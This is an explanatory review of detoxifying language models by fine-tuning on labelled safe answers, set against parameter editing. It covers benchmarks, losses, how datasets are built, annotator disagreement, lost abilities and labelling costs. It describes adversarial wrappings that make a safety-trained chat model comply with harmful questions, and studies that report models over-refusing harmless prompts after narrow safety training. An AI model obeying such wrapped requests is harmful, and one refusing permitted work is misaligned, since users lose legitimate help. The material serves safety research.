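# Detoxifying language models by fine-tuning on labelled harmless data: robustness, annotation cost and comparison with parameter editing

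## What detoxification means and how fine-tuning is meant to achieve it

Large language models learn to write from web text, which includes abuse, threats and instructions for committing crimes. Detoxification means changing such a model so that it no longer produces toxic text or helpful answers to harmful requests. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on prompts paired with the answers the model should give. For detoxification, the pairs are harmless data, meaning that a person or another model has written or checked each answer to make sure it is safe, even where the prompt asks for something dangerous. A rival approach, parameter editing, makes a small change to chosen weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and leaves the rest alone.

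### Two tasks with one name

Researchers use the word "detoxification" for two tasks. The older one concerns offensive wording, and Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues introduced its standard test in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). They took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, cut each in half, and had language models finish the first halves. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, each up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, then rated each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

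Gehman and colleagues reported the highest toxicity score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more. Lower is better on both measures. Even for inoffensive prompts, OpenAI's GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation 48% of the time. Further training on non-toxic web documents reduced that share to 23%, and the share for toxic prompts from 88% to 59%. This was an early method similar to fine-tuning on harmless data, although the documents contained no requests that a model should refuse.

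The newer task concerns the help that chat models give. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this task called SafeEdit. It covers nine kinds of harm, including illegal activity, privacy violations and physical danger as well as offensive language. A model passes an item if a small language model classifies its answer as safe.

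A polite reply can still be harmful. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a question about making an illegal drug, to which an accurate, step-by-step reply is both helpful and extremely harmful. They therefore had annotators judge question and answer together, since a good answer can also make a risky question harmless. Perspective API is poorly suited to such exchanges because it scores toxicity and, as Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Llama Guard*, has no category for illegal weapons or self-harm. Wang and colleagues found the public moderation services too inaccurate for SafeEdit and trained their own classifier.

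Scores from the two tasks can't be converted into each other, even when the numbers are close. GPT-2's 48% is a failure rate over 25 attempts, for a model with no safety training that was finishing sentences from the web. The 44% that LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, scored on SafeEdit is a success rate, the share of hostile requests it answered safely. Progress on one task is also weak evidence of progress on the other, because a model can stop swearing and still explain how to commit fraud.

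Even within the older task, comparisons need care, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon and colleagues, 2023) rescored old material with a later version, which changed the ranking of models on a widely used public benchmark. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of RealToxicityPrompts prompts counted as toxic fell by 49%, though their text was unchanged.

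Researchers also disagree about what a score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic, since Jigsaw had calibrated the model. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated, because Jigsaw normalised them on a collection that was half toxic and half not. If they are right, a score of 0.5 means a text has a 50% chance of being toxic only in a collection with that same balance, which no real body of text has.

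The older task is still in use. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, applied it to models without safety training and had to rerun every competing method because Perspective had changed. Such reruns will soon be impossible, since Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service.

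### From next-word prediction to a loss for safe answers

A language model does one thing at a time. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer *Y* to a prompt *X* is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{i} P(y_i \mid X, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

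SFT raises this product for the answers in the training data. It does so by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from giving the answer it should:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log P(Y_{\text{safe}} \mid X)$$

Suppose the prompt is "May I borrow your car?" and the answer in the data is "Sorry, no." Count each word as one token and ignore the punctuation. If the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.2, and "no" a probability of 0.5 after "Sorry", the whole answer has a probability of 0.1. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, which is 2.30. The training program calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the loss, then changes it slightly in that direction. If the two probabilities rise to 0.8 and 0.9, the loss drops to 0.33. It would reach zero only if the model gave both words a probability of 1. Real training repeats this over thousands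 of pairs and, as Wang and colleagues note, usually adjusts every weight.

In the example, the first word, "Sorry", accounts for 1.61 of the initial loss of 2.30. The model predicts "no" with "Sorry" already in place, so this training pair gives it no practice in declining after a different opening. The loss includes no harmful answers, so they become less likely only because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. The loss also covers only the prompts in the data, so the model's behaviour on other prompts depends on how well the training carries over to them.

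Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the usual companion and rival of SFT, puts the bad answer into the loss as well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate reward model on people's choices between answers and then train the language model to earn high rewards. DPO skips the reward model. It needs a preferred answer and a rejected answer for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the starting model for comparison. Divide an answer's probability under the changing model by its probability under the frozen copy, and call the result $g_+$ for the preferred answer and $g_-$ for the rejected one. The loss for the pair is then:

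$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log (g_+ / g_-)\big)$$

Both ratios start at 1 because the two models are identical before training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the model still ranks wrongly count for more in each update. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so DPO makes the safe answer relatively more likely but does not guarantee that its absolute probability rises. Developers normally run SFT first and use the result as the frozen copy. For detoxification, they then need both a safe and a harmful answer to every prompt.

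The measured effect of DPO depends on the training data and the scorer. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to GPT-2 medium on the older task, using about 6,000 pairs. The average Perspective score on a set of especially provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) used the same model and prompts, but with 2,000 pairs from the same dataset and a different scorer, Detoxify. Toxicity fell from 48% to 36%. Because both the data and the scorer differed, these figures alone cannot show how much each explains the discrepancy.

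### The parts of a transformer layer

Editing a model requires choosing which weights to change. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which every layer updates. The layer's attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward block then processes each token's hidden state separately. Both add their output to the hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

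The feed-forward block contains two weight matrices. The first compares the hidden state with a large set of stored patterns, and a simple function turns each comparison into an activation, a number that is large when the pattern fits. The second is the value matrix. It holds one vector for each pattern, and the block's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its activation:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

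GPT-2 medium, a small model by current standards, has 24 layers, a hidden state of 1,024 numbers and 4,096 value vectors in each layer. The prompt affects the activations $m_i$ but not the vectors $v_i$. Each vector makes some words more likely and others less so, and Lee and colleagues found several that promote insults and swear words. Training can keep such a vector from shaping the output by changing the vector itself, or by changing the input to the block so that the vector's activation stays low. The second method leaves the vector in the model, unused, and much of the case for parameter editing depends on this difference.

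### Hostile prompts and the case against fine-tuning

An adversarial prompt is a harmful request wrapped or reworded so that a model trained to refuse it will comply. In the SafeEdit benchmark, each adversarial prompt combines a harmful question with one of 48 wrappings. Most of these wrappings change the apparent setting of the conversation but not the intention of the question. Any wrapping can be combined with any question, so a tester can change one and keep the other fixed.

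Wrapping the questions in other text made LLaMA2-7B-Chat much less safe, although Meta had already trained the model for safety. When Wang and colleagues asked the questions plainly, it answered 84% of them safely. It answered 44% safely when the questions were wrapped, and 22% when the same questions were given different wrappings.

The main objection to SFT is therefore that it may not be robust. Wang and colleagues argue that SFT and DPO bypass the weights that produce harmful text without disabling them, so an unfamiliar prompt can still trigger harmful output. They build on Lee and colleagues, who studied DPO in GPT-2 medium on the older task of avoiding rude words. It is an open question whether the same explanation holds for a chat model that has learned to refuse. A more practical question is whether including adversarial prompts in the training data is enough to protect a model when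 a harmful request is wrapped in a way it wasn't trained on.

The other objection is cost. Uppaal and colleagues describe good preference data as expensive to create and warn that DPO performs worse when some of the labels are wrong. Ji and colleagues, who employed more than 70 annotators, also call large-scale labelling costly. Yet GPT-4 wrote the safe answers in SafeEdit, and people corrected those that the classifier flagged. Researchers therefore need to measure how much human work a usable dataset requires, which may differ between writing safe replies and judging doubtful ones.

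Proponents of parameter editing claim that it avoids both problems. Wang and colleagues report that updating only the value matrix of one layer, for a few steps on a single example, made models answer a wide range of other adversarial prompts safely, with a relatively minor loss of general ability. Uppaal and colleagues used a different editing method on the older task and found that toxicity dropped markedly with as few as 50 pairs.

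*Adaptive Detoxification*, a 2025 paper on a method named ToxEdit, identifies over-editing as a common fault of existing methods and aims to protect the model's general capabilities from it. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) read the output of edited models and found that many answers classified as safe were a single word repeated. A high safety score may therefore reflect either learned refusal or a loss of the ability to write, and only learned refusal would be an improvement on fine-tuning.

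## Building the labelled data and training on them

To train a model to refuse harmful requests, developers must first decide what counts as harmful, collect such requests and obtain an acceptable answer to each. They then check the answers, usually mix in ordinary requests, and run the training. Wang and colleagues described how they did this for SafeEdit in enough detail to follow. They did not mix in ordinary requests, which may have caused one of their models to lose most of its ability to answer factual questions.

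### Writing a harm policy

A harm policy lists the kinds of content a model should not produce and, ideally, explains how to treat doubtful cases. SafeEdit's policy covers nine categories: offensive language, bias, physical harm, mental harm, illegal activity, unethical conduct, privacy violations, pornography and politics. Each has a one-sentence description, and most describe a harm, such as disclosing someone's address without consent. The description for politics gives only a subject (political views, politicians, policies and events), so a model that refused everything in this category would refuse to discuss an election.

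Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) used a finer scheme in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, labelling 265,000 question-answer pairs with 19 categories and three levels of severity. Severity levels let a developer treat bomb-making more strictly than bad language, but they give annotators more borderline cases to disagree about.

A short labelling policy leaves many decisions to the annotator. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, give the example of a ban on offensive language that does not say whether someone may quote such language in order to teach. They also note that BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, two popular safety datasets, provide safe and unsafe labels without detailed guidelines. Anyone who trains on such data adopts a policy that nobody has fully written down. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026)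 avoided collecting new data by using three existing datasets, but relabelled all of them because its criteria for harm were different.

### Collecting harmful questions

For SafeEdit, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the description of each of the nine categories and asked for 60 questions per category that OpenAI's usage policy would forbid it to answer, making 540 in total. This method is quick and covers every category equally. But because all the questions come from one model and are based on one company's policy, they probably resemble each other more than real users' requests do.

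For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) drew 2,000 questions at random from a public collection by the AI company Anthropic. Hired workers had written the questions while trying to get harmful answers out of a chat model. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 turn each question into an instruction, so that a question about how to do something became an order to write a guide to it. Models trained on the original questions obeyed harmful instructions more often than models trained on the instructions or on an even mixture of the two, although the topics were the same. Safety training evidently carried over less well from one way of asking to another than a person might expect.

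A developer can also pick prompts from a larger set. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's hidden state into many features. Many of these features respond to a recognisable theme, such as biological weapons. They counted a feature as related to safety if harmful prompts activated it more often than ordinary prompts did. A program then repeatedly chose the prompt that added the most new safety features per word.

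They compared this method with random sampling, using each to pick 1,200 prompts from the same collection of harmful instructions and training the same model on each sample. On one benchmark's adversarial prompts, the model gave unsafe answers 19.7% of the time after training on the random sample and 10.0% after training on the sample this method chose. Grouping prompts by overall meaning and sampling from the groups helped much less (17.8%). The variety of harms in a dataset can therefore matter a good deal, even at a fixed size.

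### Plain questions or adversarial ones

Bianchi and colleagues left adversarial prompts out of their training data. They argued that direct requests are the most common kind, and they expected expert attackers to get round their models anyway. Wang and colleagues instead put every training question inside an adversarial prompt. They gathered the 48 prompts from websites and research papers, or wrote them themselves, and edited them until they worked in all nine categories.

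They then divided both the questions and the wrappings. Of the 60 questions in each category, 30 went into the training set, 20 into the validation set (for adjusting settings) and 10 into the test set. Each set received 15 wrappings of its own, and the last three wrappings stayed in reserve as a further test. Combining every question in a set with every wrapping gave the published sizes:

| Set | Questions | Wrappings | Items |
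|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 270 | 15 | 4,050 |
| Validation | 180 | 15 | 2,700 |
| Test | 90 | 15 | 1,350 |

Because the sets share no questions or wrappings, the test measures whether training carries over to new ones. The item counts overstate how varied the data are, because the 4,050 training items contain only 270 different questions, each in 15 different wrappings.

The experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that a training set needs both plain harmful requests and adversarial ones, which are disguised. When their selection program did not account for length, it tended to select long prompts, many of them adversarial. A model trained on this selection gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of one set of adversarial prompts, compared with 24.3% for a model trained on a random sample. On one set of plain harmful questions, however, its rate of unsafe answers was higher, at 5.8% compared with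 1.7%.

### Obtaining safe answers

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write SafeEdit's safe answers. They showed it only the bare question, without the wrapping, and told it to apologise first and then explain why it could not help. GPT-4 rarely has trouble refusing a bare question, so this method reliably produces safe answers, but the answers are very uniform. DPO also needs unsafe answers, so the researchers gave the wrapped questions to an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and confirmed by hand that most of its replies were unsafe.

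A model can easily learn a uniform refusal, but it may overuse it. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on several small safety datasets and found that some models repeated a stock refusal from the data even when the request was harmless. The alternative is to write answers that help with whatever is harmless in a request and decline the rest. Li and colleagues had a language model write such answers for part of their data. These answers take more judgement to write and check because they can help with too much or too little.

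Developers can sometimes get pairs for DPO from existing data. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* grouped the answers in BeaverTails by prompt, dropped every prompt that lacked either a safe or an unsafe answer, and matched each safe answer with each unsafe answer to the same prompt. From another dataset, with two answers per prompt, it kept only the prompts whose answers had different labels.

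For the older task of avoiding offensive language, researchers can train models without using refusals. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, had a language model rewrite hateful sentences in inoffensive words while keeping the meaning as close as possible. After they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the rewritten text, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 42% to 18%. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, used a toxicity classifier instead of human labels to trace which parts of the training text made a model toxic, and then penalised the model for learning them. Rewriting would not work for the newer task, because wording instructions for fraud politely does not make them harmless.

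### Checking the answers

Wang and colleagues used a classifier to label most of GPT-4's answers as safe or unsafe. To build it, they sampled 200 answers from each of the nine categories, 1,800 in all. Two experts marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and a third decided when they disagreed. The researchers used half of these answers to train the classifier, a third to adjust it and the remaining 300 to test it. They started from a version of RoBERTa-large, a small language model, that others had already adapted to judge replies to adversarial prompts. That version was right on 86% of the test answers, and the retrained one on about 97%.

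People corrected the answers that the classifier flagged, but the procedure did not require anyone to read the others. The classifier's 97% accuracy combines safe answers wrongly flagged with unsafe answers missed, so it does not show how many unsafe answers were missed. The same classifier also scores models on the finished benchmark, so any kind of unsafe answer it tends to miss can enter the training data and then go undetected in testing.

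Safety data that researchers call "manually labelled" is often a mixture of model and human work. In SafeEdit, models wrote the questions and both the safe and unsafe answers. People labelled 1,800 answers for the classifier, corrected what it flagged and edited the text wrapped around the questions. Bianchi and colleagues did more by hand, reviewing the safe answers that GPT-3.5 had written. However, when they turned questions into instructions, they checked only some examples to see whether the answers still fitted. Li and colleagues had one professional annotator inspect 200 of their 1,200 harmless prompts that look harmful, and the annotator found 91% of the 200 suitable. If that sample was typical, about 100 unsuitable prompts stayed in the data.

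### Disagreement, errors and bias in the labels

Even careful annotators disagree about what is harmful. Two people and a language model judged the same 1,050 pairs of prompts and answers for *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026). All three agreed on 90% of the pairs, but most of the answers were harmless, and it is easy to agree on those. One person marked 161 pairs as harmful, the other marked 103 and the model marked 163, so the two people must have disagreed about at least 58.

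Most of these disagreements concerned safe answers to malicious prompts. Oesterling and colleagues suggest a likely reason, which is that many datasets give a prompt and its answer a single label, and some annotators judge the whole exchange even when told to judge only the answer. In building harmless data, an annotator who made this mistake would mark the best training pairs, those in which a safe answer follows a malicious prompt, as harmful and so remove them from the set.

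Adversarial prompts are even harder to label reliably. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel WildGuardMix prompts on which a group of classifiers had been unsure. The new labels matched the originals for only 72% of the prompts, and adversarial prompts accounted for much of the difference. The annotators also disagreed with one another, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Because the researchers chose difficult prompts, the 28% mismatch is not an error rate for the whole dataset, but it does suggest that labels are least reliable for the prompts that matter most to robustness.

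Some labels are wrong. *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs* (2023) shows an example from the Anthropic collection in which a harmful text is labelled harmless. In SFT, such an error trains the model to imitate a harmful answer. Bianchi and colleagues avoided this problem in their training pairs by taking only the questions from that collection and obtaining new answers.

Oesterling and colleagues sort annotator disagreements by cause because each cause needs a different remedy. Annotators who misunderstand the task need better training and closer checks. A vague policy needs rewriting. If annotators hold different values, the developer has to decide whose view the model should follow. The usual majority vote hides the cause of a disagreement. SafeEdit's process does too, because a third expert settles the label without recording why the first two disagreed.

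A majority vote does not correct a bias that most annotators share. If few of them speak a certain dialect, the rest may all mistake a neutral or friendly expression for an insult, and agreement scores would be high despite the error. A model trained on their labels could then learn to treat speakers of the dialect as abusive and refuse their harmless requests.

Studies of who does the labelling are only indirect evidence about this risk, because an annotator's demographic group is different from the dialect of the text. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of the safety of AI-generated images, women rated harm to themselves and to others higher than men did. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found no consistent or substantial bias towards any demographic group when language models did the labelling. The models disagreed with human annotators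 mainly on items where the humans disagreed with each other.

*IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's safety judgements with those of human reviewers in several South Asian languages. Agreement (kappa) was 0.69 for Hindi, 0.67 for Bengali and 0.65 for Marathi. Agreement varied more by subject, from 0.71 for harmful instructions to 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. Replacing human reviewers with a language model is therefore most defensible for clear cases, and developers still need people for ambiguous ones.

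### How many safety examples a model needs

Later work builds on a study by Bianchi and colleagues, who added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and used them to fine-tune Meta's first LLaMA model, which had no safety training. Without any safety examples, 44 of the first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it greatly. With 2,000, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about killing weeds. Citing this study, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a model will answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely if about 5% of its training data are refusals.

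Recent studies report success with even fewer examples. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Training on 40,000 examples reduced the success rate of attacks from between 19% and 38% to between 1% and 2.5%, and 700 selected examples had a comparable effect. *SafeSteer* (2026) uses only 100 samples, but unlike in ordinary SFT, the model learns from a copy of itself that the researchers have steered towards refusal.

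Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the reasoning model s1.1-7B on as few as ten examples. Before fine-tuning, it gave safe answers to 38% of harmful prompts on average across three benchmarks. Ten examples raised that average to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset they came from, and about 1,000 examples raised it to 98% or more.

These small numbers probably depend on what the model has already learned. *SafeSteer* states that its method requires a model that can already refuse, and the same may be true of the ten examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model from which s1.1-7B descends, scored 83% on the same three benchmarks, so it could refuse before the reasoning training weakened that ability. Ten examples may have been enough to restore it. They would hardly be enough for a model like the one Bianchi and colleagues used, which had never learned to refuse and needed hundreds.

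Training on very small sets can also make a model refuse harmless prompts. Before safety training, s1.1-7B answered every harmless prompt in a test for over-refusal. After training on ten examples, it answered between 30% and 52% of them. The best result with a full dataset was 81%, using R1-ACT. The full R1-ACT dataset includes requests that the model should recognise as harmless, whereas the ten examples sampled from it were all harmful.

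Li and colleagues compared small and large datasets most directly, since they trained the same two models on each with identical settings. The table shows safe answers averaged over six sets of harmful prompts and wrong refusals averaged over five sets of harmless ones. TRIDENT-Edge contains only harmful prompts, which a model generated. WildJailbreak contains both harmful and harmless prompts and draws on tactics from real conversations.

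| Training data | LLaMA 3.1: safe answers | LLaMA 3.1: wrong refusals | Qwen3.5-9B: safe answers | Qwen3.5-9B: wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 97.7% | 52.1% | 94.9% | 35.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 98.0% | 49.2% | 97.3% | 40.4% |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 82.3% | 36.8% | 89.8% | 33.2% |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 89.3% | 28.5% | 89.9% | 28.5% |
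| Li and colleagues' own 2,400 | 95.6% | 27.7% | 90.3% | 15.9% |

The extra data usually improved safety only slightly. Going from 2,400 examples to 262,000 raised Qwen's rate of safe answers by a tenth of a percentage point, but LLaMA's by seven points. The composition of the data made a larger difference. Half of Li and colleagues' own examples are harmless prompts that look harmful, and the models trained on this set made the fewest wrong refusals but gave a few more unsafe answers than those trained on TRIDENT-Edge. A few hundred to a few thousand well-chosen examples therefore seem to be enough to teach a model of this size to refuse familiar kinds of request. Whether the refusals hold against unfamiliar attacks is a separate question.

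### Choices in training

The share of ordinary requests enters the training directly. If a fraction *s* of the examples are safety pairs, the average loss is:

$$L = s \, L_{\text{safety}} + (1 - s) \, L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Each term is the SFT loss averaged over examples of that kind. With 1,000 safety pairs and 20,000 ordinary ones, *s* is just under 0.05, so ordinary requests have most of the influence on how the weights change. If *s* is 1, the second term disappears and nothing in the loss preserves the model's other abilities. They survive only if the weight changes happen not to disturb them.

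A developer must also choose which weights to train. Wang and colleagues adjusted all of them for SFT. Bianchi and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix *W* and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here *B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* is a short, wide one, and the width of *B* is called the rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. A correction of rank 4, the rank Bianchi and colleagues chose, has only 32,768, or 0.2% as many. Training so few weights takes far less memory. A variant called QLoRA saves more by storing the frozen weights at low precision. *R1-ACT* (2025) used it to train a model of eight billion weights on one graphics processor in 90 minutes.

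One comparison suggests that adapters also protect a model's abilities, but it deserves only limited weight. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the same rewritten safety answers, once in full and once with QLoRA. Full training produced 96% safe answers and an average of 49% on four reasoning tests, while QLoRA reached 99% and 59%. However, the two runs also differed in learning rate and in the number of passes through the data. In addition, QLoRA training on the original answers left the scores on all three refusal benchmarks unchanged to the decimal, which suggests a failed run or a reporting error.

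The number of passes over the training data varies between studies, with little explanation. Li and colleagues made two, Bianchi and colleagues made four, and Xie and colleagues made five for full training and fifteen for QLoRA. Bianchi and colleagues also tested the model on held-out examples every 50 steps and kept the best version, which guards against training for too long. This matters more for small datasets, because a model that sees the same few hundred refusals many times can memorise their wording.

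### What the model loses

Fine-tuning on safe answers can damage abilities that have nothing to do with safety. After SFT on SafeEdit, the score of Mistral-7B-v0.1 on a test of factual questions fell from 51.24 to 10.25. LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which Wang and colleagues trained on the same data, barely changed, going from 55.15 to 54.63. Other studies show a similar spread:

| Study | Model | Harmless requests in the training data | Test | Before | After |
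|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | None | Factual questions | 51.2 | 10.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | None | Factual questions | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| Bianchi and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | 20,000 ordinary ones | Yes-or-no questions | 77.2 | 77.1 |
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct | 1,200 that look harmful | Exam questions | 68.4 | 66.9 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Some | Four reasoning tests | 57.8 | 21.1 |

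For Bianchi and colleagues, "before" means a model trained only on the ordinary requests, and "after" means one also trained on 2,000 safety examples. An early paper, *The Poison of Alignment* (Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues, 2023), reported instead that refusals and similar answers in instruction data made models 4% to 33% worse on reasoning benchmarks.

One possible cause of Mistral's collapse is the lack of ordinary requests in its training data. Every prompt in SafeEdit's SFT data was adversarial and every answer was a refusal, so *s* was 1, and a model could reduce its loss by learning to apologise whatever the prompt. When Wang and colleagues edited Mistral instead of fine-tuning it, the edited models similarly tended to apologise and decline to answer when asked which city the International Criminal Court sits in. The same explanation fits Bianchi and colleagues' study, where ordinary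 requests made up more than nine-tenths of the data and the score barely changed.

This explanation remains an inference, and it cannot fully account for the results. LLaMA2-7B-Chat had the same one-sided data and kept its score. Meta had already trained that model to converse and to refuse, so it probably needed smaller changes than Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had no comparable safety training. Mistral's score for summarising news articles also rose from 16.43 to 20.59 after SFT, which would be unlikely if the model had answered every request with an apology.

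The wording of the answers may also matter. Xie and colleagues attribute much of the damage to s1.1-7B to safety answers that other models had written in a style unlike its own. When they had s1.1-7B rewrite one dataset's answers in its own words before training on them, its reasoning average was 48.7 instead of 18.5, while its safety score was 96.3 instead of 99.5. The R1-ACT data in the table included harmless requests, but reasoning still suffered badly, so a mixed dataset does not always protect a model. GPT-4 wrote all the safe answers in SafeEdit, so unfamiliar wording could have contributed to Mistral's losses too. Wang and colleagues did not report a run with ordinary requests added. Such a run, with the safe answers unchanged, would help to separate the effect of the wording from that of leaving out ordinary requests.

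## What the labels cost

A few thousand safety pairs can cost about 40 dollars or more than 5,000, depending mainly on whether a model or a person produces them. Published prices are hard to compare because some cover a single yes-or-no judgement and others a whole conversation. Most also leave out the researchers' own time.

### The parts of the bill

When people do the labelling, the cost is roughly:

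$$C = \frac{n \, k \, p}{u} + E + R$$

The developer needs *n* usable items, has *k* people label each one, and pays *p* for each label. The usable share *u* is the fraction of paid work good enough to keep. *E* is the cost of expert time, and *R* is the cost of relabelling when the harm policy changes.

Paying for answers that are later discarded can more than double the price of usable examples. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and language models interpret the word "they", crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) cost 40.98 dollars per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay all of them but kept only some workers' answers, so 100 usable examples cost 93.33 dollars. Local students, whom the researchers had recruited carefully, cost more per 100 examples, at 68.75 dollars, but less per usable example.

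Labels about harm often need a second opinion. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers agreed on safety only 67% of the time, even when they judged it separately from helpfulness. When they gave one overall preference instead, agreement fell to 62%, and the researchers' approval rate, based on inspecting a tenth of the work, fell from at least 90% to below 80%. Asking about safety and helpfulness separately can therefore save money by making more of the labels usable, although answering two questions takes longer than answering one.

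A developer can also collect second labels for only part of the data. For *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a small team labelled answers as safe or unsafe, compared their labels on overlapping subsets and settled disagreements by discussion. If a tenth of the items receive a second label, *k* is 1.1 instead of 2.

Expert time is harder to price, partly because experts sometimes work unpaid. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) describes an earlier dataset of factual errors for which annotators with relevant degrees earned 25 dollars an hour, and two of them labelled each response. Six people with mental health backgrounds labelled data for *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025). Two earned 20 yuan an hour, and the other four, two licensed counsellors and two researchers with doctorates, volunteered. A company that needed such experts to label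 thousands of items could hardly rely on volunteers.

### Where the estimate of 1.30 dollars comes from

A common estimate for human preference data is 1.30 to 1.55 dollars per item. It goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), for which 324 US crowdworkers tried to make Anthropic's models misbehave. At each turn of a conversation, the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, which produced a preference pair. The project collected 38,961 conversations, and the crowdworkers cost at least 60,000 dollars.

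Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, used this total to estimate a price per conversation. Dividing 60,000 dollars by about 39,000 conversations gives 1.54 dollars, or 1.33 dollars if divided by about 45,000, their figure for the publicly released dataset. They adopted a deliberately low estimate of 1.30 dollars and checked that their conclusions held for any price from 1.00 to 1.60 dollars.

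The estimate is probably low even for wages alone. Ganguli and colleagues paid most workers $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 each. The estimate also covers only choosing between replies, whereas SFT needs people to write safe ones. The researchers also doubted whether a crowdworker without training in chemistry could tell how harmful an answer about making drugs was.

According to Ganguli and colleagues, engineering work and the cost of training and running the models raised the total to at least ten times the crowdworkers' wages. That makes at least 600,000 dollars, or about 15 dollars per conversation.

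### Equal budgets for people and models

Synthetic data are examples that a model has written or labelled. Earlier studies usually compared equal numbers of synthetic and human examples, which ignores the difference in price. Banerjee and colleagues instead compared synthetic and human data that cost the same amount. They trained three base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) with SFT and then DPO, at budgets of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 dollars. They also tested human data at a budget of 13,000 dollars, enough for 10,000 examples.

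The two tasks were giving helpful answers and summarising forum posts. A separate language model compared each trained model's output with a reference answer on 2,048 test items. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won.

An eight-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations or posts for the synthetic pairs, along with two candidate responses to each. A larger model then voted 32 times on which response was better, and the majority vote became the label. At commercial prices, a pair cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarisation. Writing all the helpfulness data cost $15.56, while judging it cost $1,052.67. A single vote per pair would have reduced the price to about a twentieth of a cent, but the labels might have been less reliable.

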